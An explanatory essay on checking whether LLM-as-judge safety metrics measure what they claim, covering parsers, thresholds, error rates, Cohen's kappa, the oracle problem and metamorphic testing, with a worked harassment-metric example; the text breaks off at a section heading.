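# Verifying that LLM-as-judge safety metrics measure what they claim

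## What a judge-based safety metric claims to measure

In LLM-as-a-judge, one large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, assesses the output of another. In safety work, the assessing model, or judge, reads a reply or a record of an AI agent's actions and returns a verdict or score under a written policy, or rubric. A judge-based safety metric is a figure computed from many such verdicts, such as the percentage of a chatbot's replies marked harmful. Developers use judges because people cannot grade as many replies as testing requires, and simpler software misses too much. Song (2026) recalls in *Scoring Scorers* that early versions of PyRIT, Microsoft's tool for testing AI systems by attacking them, could look for the word "Sorry" to decide whether a model had refused a request.

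LLM judges are now used in benchmarks, automated red-teaming and guardrails. Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, depend on judges to mark replies. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) describes one that uses a group of judge models across eleven hazard categories. In automated red-teaming, a program sends hostile requests to a model and a judge decides which worked. In PyRIT, a verdict of "true" ends a multi-turn attack, so a false alarm cuts the test short. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) also discusses their use in guardrails, the filters that check messages in a live product, where a false alarm blocks a legitimate reply.

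Judge verdicts also inform release decisions. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that developers cite benchmark results in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model, and that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Such rules mostly don't specify what makes an evaluation valid, so developers still have much of the say over which prompts, judge and threshold to use.

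Suppose a company wants to know how often its workplace chatbot harasses people. It collects 500 replies and has a judge score each one from 0 (no harassment) to 1 (severe harassment) under the company's policy. The company counts every reply that scores above 0.5 as harassing. Twenty do, so it reports that 4% of replies are harassing.

### From one request to the percentage

One of the 500 items begins with a user asking for a message to a colleague who has missed two deadlines. The requests limit what a metric can find, and a poor selection makes the figure unreliable even before a judge scores the responses. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reread ten prompts that an earlier study had classed as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activity. They found that complying would clearly violate the policy for only one. Seven were borderline,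 and two were clearly harmless.

The chatbot answers with a draft that calls the colleague an idiot. This reply is complete and readable, but others may be empty, cut short or garbled, and a judge may grade those too. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a judge that flagged replies containing only a marker for an unknown word or for the end of the text.

Software then pastes the request and the reply into the judge prompt, beside the policy, which here defines harassment as text that demeans or threatens a person. The UK government's AI Security Institute publishes a template of this kind for tests of toxicity, refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where items don't have individual right answers. Some judge prompts contain no policy. The judge for HarmEval, one of the benchmarks in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, for example, marks whether a reply raises an ethical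 concern. The way a prompt defines its grades can also reverse the count. In the institute's sycophancy example, "CORRECT" means that the reply shows *no* sycophancy. A developer who copied that layout for harassment and counted the "CORRECT" grades as incidents would report 96% instead of 4%.

The judge writes a sentence of reasoning and the score 0.7. This output may be wrong. Song's team saw off-topic replies flagged as harmful, and harmful content missed when it came with disclaimers and polite words. The output can also contradict itself. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning about agent transcripts often disagreed with the score it returned, and they replaced it with another model for that benchmark. Some scores fall outside the permitted scale, as 671 of one judge's 8,400 expected scores did in *Screening LLM Judges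 Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach. A judge may also decline to answer, so *JudgeSense* (2026) classifies every call as a verdict, a refusal or malformed output, and treats refusals and malformed outputs differently.

A parser, a small program that extracts the verdict from the judge's text, now has to find the 0.7. Simple parser errors can have large effects. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a pilot run in which the parser looked for the string "CORRECT" first. Because "INCORRECT" contains that string, the parser recorded every "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT", and the run showed 190 correct answers, 10 retracted and none wrong. The researchers noticed only because they had read transcripts containing wrong answers. Errors from a default verdict are harder to notice. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*,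 Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) ran debates between pairs of judges in which an unreadable first-round verdict became a vote for answer A. Their software had not logged which verdicts were unreadable, so they could not tell how much of the result came from the default. A fallback does no harm if the developer states it and counts its use. For example, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) scores unreadable verdicts as failures and reports that none occurred in 72,620 judged outputs.

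The metric then compares the score with the threshold, and 0.7 is above 0.5. Readers of the resulting percentage seldom see this choice of threshold. Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks*, the documentation of another red-teaming tool, gives a default of 0.3, which counts partial engagement with a hostile request as a success; a threshold of 0.7 counts only substantial compromise. Tools also differ on ties. PyRIT's threshold function, as Microsoft documents it, counts a score equal to the threshold as true, whereas the harassment metric requires a score above it. According to Microsoft's *Float-Scale Scorers*, PyRIT also converts five-point ratings to the 0–1 range. If the conversion is linear, a 3 out of 5 becomes exactly 0.5, and with a threshold of 0.5 the two rules classify every such reply differently.

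The verdict on the insulting draft is "harassing". Other metrics need a more elaborate rule to reach a verdict. Maple and colleagues use judges that give each reply two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating hazardous behaviour as acceptable and one for supplying usable help with it. A reply violates the standard if either score reaches 2, except that only the help score applies to privacy and sexual content. Software that used the general rule on a privacy case could turn correct scores into a wrong verdict.

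Last, the company divides 20 by 500. The usual mistake in this step is using the wrong denominator. Suppose the judge had declined to score 25 of the other 480 replies and the company had dropped them. The company would report 20 out of 475, or 4.2%, but even if every score the judge gave was right, the share of all 500 replies that deserved a score above 0.5 could be anything from 4% to 9%. Refusals also tend to cluster by topic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), the judge Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of 893 test transcripts, mostly ones about cyberattacks or about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A second judge declined only 9, and the researchers dropped a transcript only when neither judge scored it. The company must also decide how to count failures of the *tested* model. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* keeps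 empty and badly formatted answers in the denominator, which is strict in a test of ability but lenient in a harassment metric, where an empty reply counts as harmless.

The judge configuration is everything between the reply and the verdict: the judge model, its prompt, its policy, its sampling settings (which control how random its output is), the parser and the threshold. Song's team gives each distinct configuration its own identifier and stores accuracy results under it, so that results measured with an old prompt are not applied to a judge with a new one. Khan and Hadfield-Menell show that the choice of judging method can greatly change the measured rate of unsafe replies. They took the prompts and judging methods of five safety benchmarks, generated one reply per prompt from each of 13 models, and had all five methods judge the same replies. On the prompts from ForbiddenQuestions,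 that benchmark's own method judged 97.4% of replies unsafe, while the other four judged roughly 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% unsafe. Because the judge model, rubric and scale all changed together, the study cannot separate their effects.

### What "4% of replies are harassing" asserts

A company that publishes the 4% figure as a fact about its chatbot is asserting several things about its judge:

1. The judge applies the policy the company wrote, and not a notion of rudeness of its own.
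2. Features that are irrelevant under the policy, such as length, layout or a polite tone, leave the verdict unchanged.
3. Features that are relevant do change it. If someone edits the insult out of the draft, the score falls.
4. The judge returns the same verdict when it reads the same reply again.
5. The judge errs equally often on every model whose figures the company compares.

A judge can satisfy some of these claims and fail others. A broken judge that returned 0 for every reply would satisfy the second and fourth, and a developer who tested only for stability would pass it. Including a policy in the prompt does not establish the first claim either. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which LLM judges frequently relied on their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the instructions.

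The fifth claim matters once there is a second figure, say 6% for a rival chatbot or for last month's version. Using the same judge for both does not guarantee that the claim holds. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. They also construct a case in which two systems each comply with half of harmful requests, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. The expected figures are still 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because the judge misses more harmful replies than it wrongly flags for the first system and does the reverse for the second.

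### Counting a judge's mistakes

Describing the direction of mistakes takes more than one number. Suppose that careful reviewers read all 500 replies under the company's policy and reach these (invented) counts:

| | Reviewers: harassing | Reviewers: not harassing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harassing | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Judge: not harassing | 10 | 470 | 480 |
| Total | 25 | 475 | 500 |

The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that the judge labels safe, here 10 of 25, or 40%. The false positive rate is the share of safe items that it labels harmful, here 5 of 475, or about 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Accuracy is the share of all replies on which the judge's label matches the reviewers', here 485 of 500, or 97%. It is high even though the judge misses 40% of the harassing replies, because those replies are rare.

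Real judges differ in how often they make each kind of mistake. Eiras and colleagues tested four safety judges on 50 harmful and 50 safe replies. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones, while WildGuard missed 2% and wrongly flagged 12%. The judges in the MLCommons benchmark passed 16.4% of violating replies and flagged 37.9% of acceptable ones. Maple and colleagues had tuned them to miss few violations, which tends to raise the number of false alarms, and they warn against treating the benchmark's unsafe-response rates as precise. The human labels they used to measure these errors have limits too, since one person labelled most of the 859 replies. The company with the chatbot usually has no correct verdicts for its 500 replies to check the judge against, a difficulty that software testers call the oracle problem.

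In red-teaming, the headline percentage is the attack success rate. Maple and colleagues define it as the number of replies to attacking prompts that the judge classes as violating, divided by the number evaluated. Researchers differ over what counts as one success. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported a rate of 89% for its new attack and 31% for an established one. The new attack got credit for a prompt if any of 392 sampled replies was harmful, while the established one had a single reply per prompt. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two rates would not be comparable even if the judge were perfect.

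### Validity and reliability

Measurement theory, which social scientists developed for abstract properties such as intelligence or democracy, distinguishes between the reliability and validity of a score. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same score, and validity is the degree to which the score reflects the property it is named after. Chehbouni and colleagues link reliability to random error, which makes results vary from one run to the next, and validity to systematic error, which pushes results in a consistent direction. In the list above, the claim about repeated verdicts concerns reliability, and the others mostly concern validity.

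A reliable metric can still be invalid. A judge that flagged every reply containing the word "idiot" could flag 4% of replies on every run, but it would flag a reply that advised the user to remove the word and miss a politely worded threat. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks, which can reproduce a score while systematically leaving out part of what they are supposed to cover. Reliability and validity are harder to separate when irrelevant features affect the judge's verdicts. Chehbouni and colleagues treat sensitivity to small changes in wording as a reliability problem, but a judge that regularly excuses harmful replies because they open with an apology is making a systematic error, which is also a validity problem.

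Convergent validity, one of seven parts of validity that Chehbouni and colleagues list, is the degree to which a score agrees with other measurements of the same property. Safety benchmarks agree less about harassment than about fraud. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked 13 models by unsafe rate within each harm category and compared the rankings across benchmarks, using a correlation on which 1 means an identical order. The average correlation was 0.842 for fraud and deception, but 0.387 for the category that joins hate, harassment and violence. That is well below the 0.719 they found when they compared this category with different harms inside a single benchmark, so a model's rank depended more on the benchmark than on the harm. They call the analysis exploratory and matched categories by their labels, so some of the disagreement may come from prompts that cover different conduct under the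 same name. A reader of the 4% figure would face the same uncertainty, because they can't tell from the word "harassing" which policy the judge applied.

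## What parsing tests, single runs and agreement scores can detect

The company with the harassment metric would normally test its judge before publishing the 4% figure. Developers mostly use three checks. A mocked parsing test replaces the judge model with a canned reply to check the software around it. A happy-path run sends an obvious case to the real judge. An agreement score compares the judge's verdicts with human labels on a fixed sample. All three find faults with little effort, but a judge can pass them all and still produce a misleading percentage.

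### Mocked parsing tests

Calls to a language model cost money and can return a different answer each time. Programmers therefore often replace the call with a mock, a stand-in that always returns the same text. A mocked test of the harassment judge could look like this:

```
judge(request, reply):
    prompt = POLICY + request + reply
    output = call_model(prompt)
    return read_score(output) > 0.5

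test:
    replace call_model with a function that ignores
        its input and returns "score: 0.7"
    verdict = judge("Write to my colleague", "You idiot...")
    check that verdict is true
```

Suppose someone accidentally deletes the judge prompt, so the second line becomes `prompt = ""`. The mock returns "score: 0.7" whatever the prompt is. The parser reads 0.7, which is above 0.5, and the test passes. It would also pass if the prompt contained the company's fraud policy, left out the chatbot's reply, or went to a much weaker model. The test covers only the parser and the threshold in the judge configuration.

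Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing LLM applications, has tests of this kind. One of its judges uses G-Eval, a method in which a model writes a list of evaluation steps and then uses them to score a text. DagsHub's *g-eval.test.ts* is a 2025 copy of the test file for that judge. In its main test, the mock returns three steps if the prompt contains the phrase that asks for them, and a score of 8 out of 10 otherwise. The text to be scored is "Test output", and the test expects a result of 0.8. Deleting the prompt for the steps would probably make this test fail, because the program would receive a score where it needs steps, but the mock would still return 8 if the scoring prompt were empty.

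Mocked tests can catch a missing prompt if they also inspect what the program sends. Another test in the same file does this by checking that custom templates for the steps and the scoring both reach the model. However, it checks only the opening words of each template, so it would still pass if the criteria were missing. The test for Promptfoo's simpler rubric judge, which DagsHub also hosts, replaces the entire judging function. That is reasonable for Promptfoo's developers, who need to know that their code handles a score properly whatever rubric a user supplies, but these tests give users no information about their own rubrics.

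Mocks are very good at finding parser errors. A single mock output of "INCORRECT" would have exposed the parser described earlier, which read every "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT". Mocks can also supply outputs that a real judge produces only rarely, such as a refusal, a score of 7 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a score exactly equal to the threshold. The *Technical Contribution Guide* for Inspect Evals, a collection of evaluations built on UK AISI's testing framework Inspect, tells contributors to use Inspect's mock model so that tests give the same result every time. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends unit tests for edge cases in text matching.

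The weakness of a canned reply is that the developer writes it, so it contains only the problems the developer thought of. Real judges produce others. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge replies to the 400 harmful requests in the benchmark HarmBench, using 12 differently worded judge prompts. Every prompt asked for the verdict in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. Even so, 4.6% of the 28,812 judgments could not be parsed. The rate was between 3.6% and 5.4% for every prompt, so one badly written prompt was not the cause. A mocked test with a valid JSON reply would have passed for all 12. (Whether to count such outputs as harmful, safe or missing is a separate decision.)

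Sometimes the judge prompt itself causes the unreadable output. The *2025* changelog of DeepEval, another open-source evaluation framework, records a case from that December. The example verdicts in some of DeepEval's judge prompts used "True" and "False", capitalized as in Python. JSON requires lower case, so a judge that copied the examples returned invalid JSON. A month earlier, the project had fixed the same mistake in its conversation simulator and added a stub model and a regression test there, but had not corrected the judge prompts. A test using a mock that returned a correct lower-case "true" would have missed the fault, because it only appears when a real model reads the prompt.

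A readable output can also contain errors that no parser can detect. Dev and colleagues found contradictions between Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning and its scores. They did not see this problem in Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 or any other model they tested, so a developer who had checked one Claude model would have had little reason to expect it in another. Promptfoo's *LLM as a Judge* recommends forcing the judge to follow a strict output format to eliminate invalid JSON, but this would not prevent the contradictions, because a format that requires a reason and a score can't make them agree.

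### Happy-path runs

A happy-path run uses the real judge on a case that should cause no trouble. Inspect Evals' instructions for coding agents, in *AGENTS.md*, include running an evaluation on two samples "to ensure the evaluation runs at all", which is about all such a run can establish. The contribution guide's instructions for people also include running a few samples (ten in the example command) and analysing the transcripts where relevant.

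The obvious test input for the harassment metric is the draft that calls a colleague an idiot. The judge labels it "harassing", as the company expects, but a judge that labels every input "harassing" would also pass this test. Adding a polite draft, which should be labeled "not harassing", would detect that judge. It would not detect a judge that only checks for the word "idiot", because that judge would label both drafts correctly.

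Even so, a single run on the right case can find serious faults that a mocked test misses. In December 2025, the documentation of Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, described the threshold for DeepEval's toxicity metric as a maximum, with 0 as a perfect score. DeepEval's *Toxicity* page now defines the score as the share of opinions in a reply that are *not* toxic, so 1 is perfect and the threshold is a minimum. If a team wrote its own rule, "flag the reply if the score is above 0.5", for the older version and then upgraded, its software would flag friendly replies and let hostile ones through. A mocked test with a canned score of 0.9 and the expected result "flagged" would still pass, because the test also relies on the old meaning of the score. Running the real metric on one plainly hostile reply would reveal the reversal.

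Small runs often miss intermittent faults. If unparseable outputs occurred independently at the 4.6% rate in Zhang's experiment, a run of two samples would have a 91% chance of containing none, and a run of ten would have a 62% chance. Inconsistent verdicts on borderline replies are even harder to catch this way, because developers choose happy-path cases that are clear.

The cases are also too obvious to show which definition of harassment the judge is using, because any sensible definition would give the same verdict on them. If someone removed the harassment policy from the judge prompt but left the rest, most capable models would still label "you idiot" as harassment. A blunt but fair criticism of the colleague's work would be more informative, if the policy is clear about how to treat it.

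### Agreement with human labels

The most informative of the usual checks is to have people label a sample of replies and count how often the judge gives the same verdict. Promptfoo recommends 30 to 50 varied examples, including successes, failures and edge cases. The developer adjusts the rubric until the judge agrees with more than 90% of the labels, then tests the judge on a holdout set of labelled examples that were not used to adjust the rubric. Much lower agreement on the holdout set means the developer has fitted the rubric to the first group. Promptfoo also advises running the holdout set every week, in case the judge changes.

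Other frameworks give similar advice. For judges that compare systems, Inspect Evals suggests starting with 50 to 100 labels from people or a stronger judge. It provides a tool that uses these labels to learn how the judge's scores correspond to them, and warns that ordinary error bars reflect only sampling noise, not differences between the judge's scale and the experts'. Giskard (2026), which makes a vulnerability scanner for AI agents, tests the scanner's judges by saving realistic attack conversations with human annotators' verdicts and automatically replaying them to see whether a judge misses any. Inspect Scout, which uses models to search transcripts of agent runs, also supports checks against known answers. Meridian Labs documents a file format for these checks in which each row holds a transcript's identifier and the expected findings, such as "deception: true", and UK AISI refers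 Inspect users to this feature.

The frameworks' own guidance goes well beyond parser tests, although it doesn't show how many teams follow it. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* used to require a validity report that covered scoring for each new evaluation the project hosted. The project no longer accepts code for new evaluations, and it now offers its former code-quality standards as an aid to self-review. In the accompanying workflow, *Evaluation Validity Review*, the reviewer checks whether a judge prompt is specific enough to tell genuine completion of a task from superficial compliance. The reviewer does this by reading the code and the prompt, which can reveal a vague prompt or a score that measures the wrong thing, but not how a particular model will apply a clear prompt.

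An agreement score averages over all replies, so it can be high even if the judge misses every harassing one. In the invented table of 500 replies, reviewers found 25 harassing. A judge that labelled every reply safe would agree with them on the other 475, or 95%, and would pass a 90% target. It would score only 50% on a sample with equal numbers of harassing and harmless replies, which is one reason to build the sample deliberately instead of taking replies as they come.

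Cohen's kappa is a common correction for this problem. It measures how far two raters agree beyond what their overall rates of each label would produce by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The company's judge flagged 4% of the replies and the reviewers flagged 5%. If the two had flagged replies independently, they would both have flagged 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.2% of them and both passed 0.96 × 0.95 = 91.2%, so they would have agreed on 91.4% by chance. They actually agreed on 97%, so kappa is (0.97 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914), or about 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge that labels everything safe gets a kappa of 0, because its 95% agreement is what chance would give.

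Kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors, because it stays the same if the two raters swap places. A judge that flagged 25 replies where reviewers flagged 20, with 15 in common, would also get 0.65, but it would overstate the harassment rate, whereas the company's judge understates it. Kappa also depends on the mix of replies. If the company's judge made errors at the same rates on a sample that was half harassing, its agreement would fall from 97% to about 79% and its kappa from 0.65 to 0.59. And kappa is evidence of accuracy only if one of the raters is a trustworthy standard. Zhang reports an average kappa of 0.62 between pairs of judge prompts, but since no human labels were involved, that figure shows only how consistent the prompts were with one another, not which of them was right.

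Two judges can have the same overall accuracy but make different kinds of errors. Dev and colleagues took 16 transcripts from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, and made two edited versions of each, one meant to violate the rubric and one meant to satisfy it. People reviewed the edits and corrected many of them. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the intended verdict on 11 of the 16 violating transcripts and 15 of the 16 satisfactory ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 14 and 12. Both judges were right on 26 of 32, or 81%, but most of Opus's errors were missed violations and most of Gemini's were false alarms. A developer who saw only the 81% scores could not detect this difference, although the samples are small enough for chance to explain some of it.

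The remedy is to report the two kinds of error separately. skills.sh's *Validate Evaluator*, another set of instructions for coding agents, asks for about 50 passing and 50 failing examples, labelled by an expert in the subject, and requires the judge to get more than 90% of each group right during development. It reserves 40–45% of the labelled data, or around 20 examples of each kind, for a final test. A test that small can reveal a bad judge but gives only a rough estimate of how accurate a good one is. If a judge catches 18 of 20 harmful replies, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from roughly 70% to 97%.

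Weekly reruns can also miss errors if the developer watches only an average. Promptfoo suggests an alert when the mean score on the holdout set moves by more than 0.1. Suppose an updated judge model misses three harmful replies that the previous version caught, and flags three harmless ones that it passed. The mean doesn't change, so no alert fires. Comparing the new verdicts with the labels one by one would show all six errors.

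Better statistics can't make up for what the sample leaves out. Dev and colleagues argue that agreement on small validation sets gives only "limited assurance" about how a judge will handle realistic variations in layout, wording or length. If every harassing reply in the company's sample contains an insult from a short list, and no harmless reply does, a judge that just searches for those insults will agree with the reviewers perfectly. The sample can't distinguish this judge from one that applies the policy, because both give the same verdict on every reply in it. In practice, some judges do well on standard test sets and badly on other material.

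The table below compares the three checks, assuming that the agreement check uses one verdict per reply. None of them can detect the last four faults. To find those, the developer needs either a second verdict on the same reply or a new verdict after changing the reply or the policy.

| Fault | Mocked parsing test | Happy-path run | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parser misreads a valid verdict | Yes, if a canned reply has that form | Only if the case produces that form | Usually |
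| The judge prompt is missing | Only if the test inspects the prompt | Usually | Yes |
| The software reads the score in the wrong direction | No, if the canned score repeats the mistake | Yes | Yes |
| The judge gives every reply the same verdict | No | Only if the case needs the other verdict | Yes, with separate error rates or kappa |
| A few per cent of outputs are unparseable | No | Rarely | Yes, if the developer counts them |
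| The judge's reasoning contradicts its score | No | Only if someone reads the output | Only where the score is wrong |
| The judge misses subtle harm | No | No | Yes, if the sample includes such cases |
| The verdict changes when the judge reads the same reply again | No | No | No |
| The verdict depends on layout or tone, which the sample does not vary | No | No | No |
| The judge relies on words that mark every harmful reply in the sample | No | No | No |
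| The judge ignores the policy, but the sample has no case where this matters | No | No | No |

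## The oracle problem and metamorphic testing

Agreement scores work only where someone has supplied the correct verdicts. A test oracle is a source that gives the correct output for a test input, and the oracle problem arises when that output is unknown or too costly to determine. The company could pay reviewers to label 100 of its 500 replies, but it would still face the oracle problem for the other 400 and for next month's replies.

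Elaine Weyuker described this problem in 1982. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* calls a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if working out the correct output is too hard in practice. People often write such programs because they don't know the answer. One example is a program that finds the shortest route through a large network, since checking its answer directly would mean comparing it with every other route. A safety judge is slightly easier to test because people can act as the oracle by reading a reply and applying the policy. However, human review is slow and expensive, and careful reviewers may disagree about borderline replies.

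### Partial substitutes for an oracle

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) surveys what testers do without a full oracle. One option is what Davis and Weyuker called a pseudo-oracle, a second program written for the same task by a separate team. Testers compare the two programs' outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, but both may still share a mistake if they agree. *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) cites work by Knight and Leveson, who found that separate teams may not produce truly independent versions. Panels of judge models have the same weakness, because the judges may not be independent either.

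An earlier version of the program can also serve as an oracle. If the company moves its harassment judge to a newer model, it can run both versions on the 500 replies and read the ones where the verdict changed. This catches new errors but not old ones that the new model repeats. The comparison also fails when the company rewrites its policy, because the old verdicts are no longer correct.

A specification, a precise statement of what the program should do, is the most direct substitute. Barr and colleagues describe three obstacles to using one. Most programs have no formal specification, existing specifications leave out details, and testers may struggle to match an abstract requirement to a concrete output. The company's harassment policy is a specification, but it is written in English, and the company needs a judge because software can't mechanically decide whether a verdict follows from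 "text that demeans or threatens a person".

Even published safety claims can be hard to use as specifications. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) extracted 56 such claims from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They could test only 29 by sending prompts to the models, and the benchmark they chose had suitable prompts for only 17 of those.

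Metamorphic testing requires less than any of these. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output for any single input, only how the outputs for related inputs must compare.

### How metamorphic testing works

Metamorphic testing began with the tests that a program passes. Testers usually set these aside, but *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) uses them to build further tests. One of its examples is a program that looks up a number's position in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. The program compares the number with the middle entry, discards the half of the list that can't contain it, and repeats. A bug makes it discard one entry too many whenever it continues into the right half. The program still correctly returns position 6 for 25. The paper uses that result to design two more tests, which look up the neighbouring entries, 18 and 40. These should be at positions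 5 and 7, but the program reports that neither number is in the list.

They also applied the idea to problems where nobody can easily check the original answer. In a network whose links work in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If a program gives 34 one way and 31 the other, it has a fault, even if nobody knows the true distance.

Liu and colleagues divide the procedure into five steps:

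1. The tester identifies a metamorphic relation, a statement of how the outputs for two or more related inputs must relate if the program is correct.
2. The tester chooses some inputs by any ordinary method. These are the source cases.
3. A transformation turns each source case into a follow-up case. In the network example, the transformation swaps A and B.
4. The program runs on both cases.
5. The tester compares the outputs. If they break the relation, the tester has found a violation.

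A relation therefore has an input part and an output part. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the correct function, x₁ is the source case and x₂ is the follow-up case. If the inputs satisfy the relation Rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy the relation Rₒ. Many relations require equal outputs, but others require one output to be larger than the other, or one set of search results to contain another. Some involve more than two inputs.

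### A worked example: the sine function

Segura, Sánchez and colleagues illustrate the method with the identity sin(π − x) = sin x. The input relation is x₂ = π − x₁, and the output relation is that the two results are equal.

Suppose a programmer computes the sine as x − x³/6 + x⁵/120, the first three terms of an infinite series, which are accurate only when x is small. The tester picks x = 1 as the source case, and the program returns 0.8417. For the follow-up case, π − 1 (about 2.1416), it returns 0.8800. The results should be equal, but they differ by 0.038, far more than rounding could explain. The tester therefore knows the program is faulty without having looked up a sine.

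The violation doesn't show which of the two outputs is wrong. The true value for both inputs is 0.8415, so the source output was nearly right and most of the error was in the follow-up output. Similarly, if a safety judge's verdict flips from "harassing" to "not harassing" after a harmless change of layout, one of the verdicts is wrong, but someone has to read the reply to find out which.

*Metamorphic Testing*, a review of the field by Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), defines a metamorphic relation as a *necessary* property of the correct function. Every correct sine program satisfies sin(π − x) = sin x, so a program that violates this relation can't be correct. But a wrong program can satisfy it too. For example, the formula 4x(π − x)/π² satisfies the relation at x = 1 because it gives 0.868 for both 1 and π − 1, although both answers are wrong.

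More relations can catch more faults. The table below tests four faulty sine programs at x = 1 against the original relation and two others:

| Faulty program | sin(π − x) = sin x | sin(−x) = −sin x | sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 | Violated: 0.842 and 0.880 | Satisfied | Violated, but only by 0.0003 |
| 4x(π − x)/π² | Satisfied | Violated: −1.679 instead of −0.868 | Violated: the sum is 1.107 |
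| 2 sin x | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated: the sum is 4 |
| −sin x | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

The last program has a sign error that makes it wrong for almost every angle, yet it satisfies all three relations. Checking a single known answer, sin(π/2) = 1, would expose the error. Liu and colleagues point out that tests with such special values are very limited in scope, but these tests complement metamorphic relations well. For example, a harassment judge with its two labels reversed would pass every test that requires an unchanged verdict but fail a happy-path run.

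The tester also has to choose a tolerance. A tolerance of 0.001 might seem reasonable for rounding errors, but it would hide the violation of 0.0003 in the first row.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts all correct behaviour, and sound if it accepts only correct behaviour. A genuine metamorphic relation gives an oracle that is complete but usually not sound. It never raises a false alarm, but it usually misses some faults.

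### How many relations are enough

Liu and colleagues measured how close a set of relations can come to a real oracle. They used a tool to make many faulty copies of five Java programs, each with one small fault, such as a wrong arithmetic operator. University students with no commercial experience learned the method and devised relations for the programs within a day. The researchers then compared the faults these relations revealed with those that random testing found, both without an oracle and with the original program as the oracle.

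A small number of diverse relations detected faults about as well as the oracle, even when the students had devised them ad hoc. The sine table shows why diversity matters, since three relations based on the same symmetry would all have missed 2 sin x. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which good relations tended to make the program behave very differently on the source and follow-up cases, so a trivial change to the input is often a weak test.

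Metamorphic testing has also found faults that other testing had missed. The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues reports that one simple relation helped researchers find more than 100 faults in GCC and LLVM, two widely used C compilers. The method found new faults in three of the seven programs in the Siemens suite, which researchers had been studying for twenty years.

These results come from conventional software. The five Java programs had clear specifications, which the researchers had checked for ambiguity before the students saw them. A few relations may be enough to test a sorting or search program, but the study gives no basis for assuming that the same number would be enough for a judge that applies a harassment policy.

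### From classifiers to language

Metamorphic testing suits machine learning because a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort inputs into categories, has no list of correct outputs for new inputs. *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (Murphy, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) describes six kinds of change to the data whose effects a tester can often predict. For instance, reordering the training examples should not affect the results of many algorithms. Some algorithms give slightly different outputs on every run, so a test for exact equality would fail even if the code were right. Barr and colleagues note that Murphy's group used looser relations for these algorithms, such as overlap between sets of results, and that other researchers compared outputs statistically.

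Xie, Ho and colleagues (2011) took this further in *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*. They tested the k-nearest neighbours and naive Bayes classifiers in the software package Weka and found faults in the naive Bayes code. They also distinguished between relations that follow from the algorithm and relations that a user would merely expect to hold. A violation of the first kind means that the code has a fault, while a violation of the second may mean only that the algorithm is wrong for the job. Relations for LLM judges are nearly all of the second kind. For example, the requirement that a judge ignore bullet points doesn't follow from the language model's design, so the developer has to derive it from the policy.

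Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) brought these ideas to everyday language tests in *Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced a method called CheckList. It uses three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers, much like a unit test. A sentiment classifier, which decides whether a text is positive or negative, should label "I didn't love the food" negative.
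- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the answer as it was, such as replacing Chicago with Dallas in a tweet about a flight.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a stated direction. Adding "You are lame" to a complaint should not make its sentiment score more positive.

Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic tests because neither needs a label for the original text. Google's commercial sentiment model failed 76.4% of cases in one set of minimum functionality tests on negation, 20.8% in an invariance test that changed place names, and 34.6% in a directional test that added negative phrases.

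### Two forerunners for harmful content

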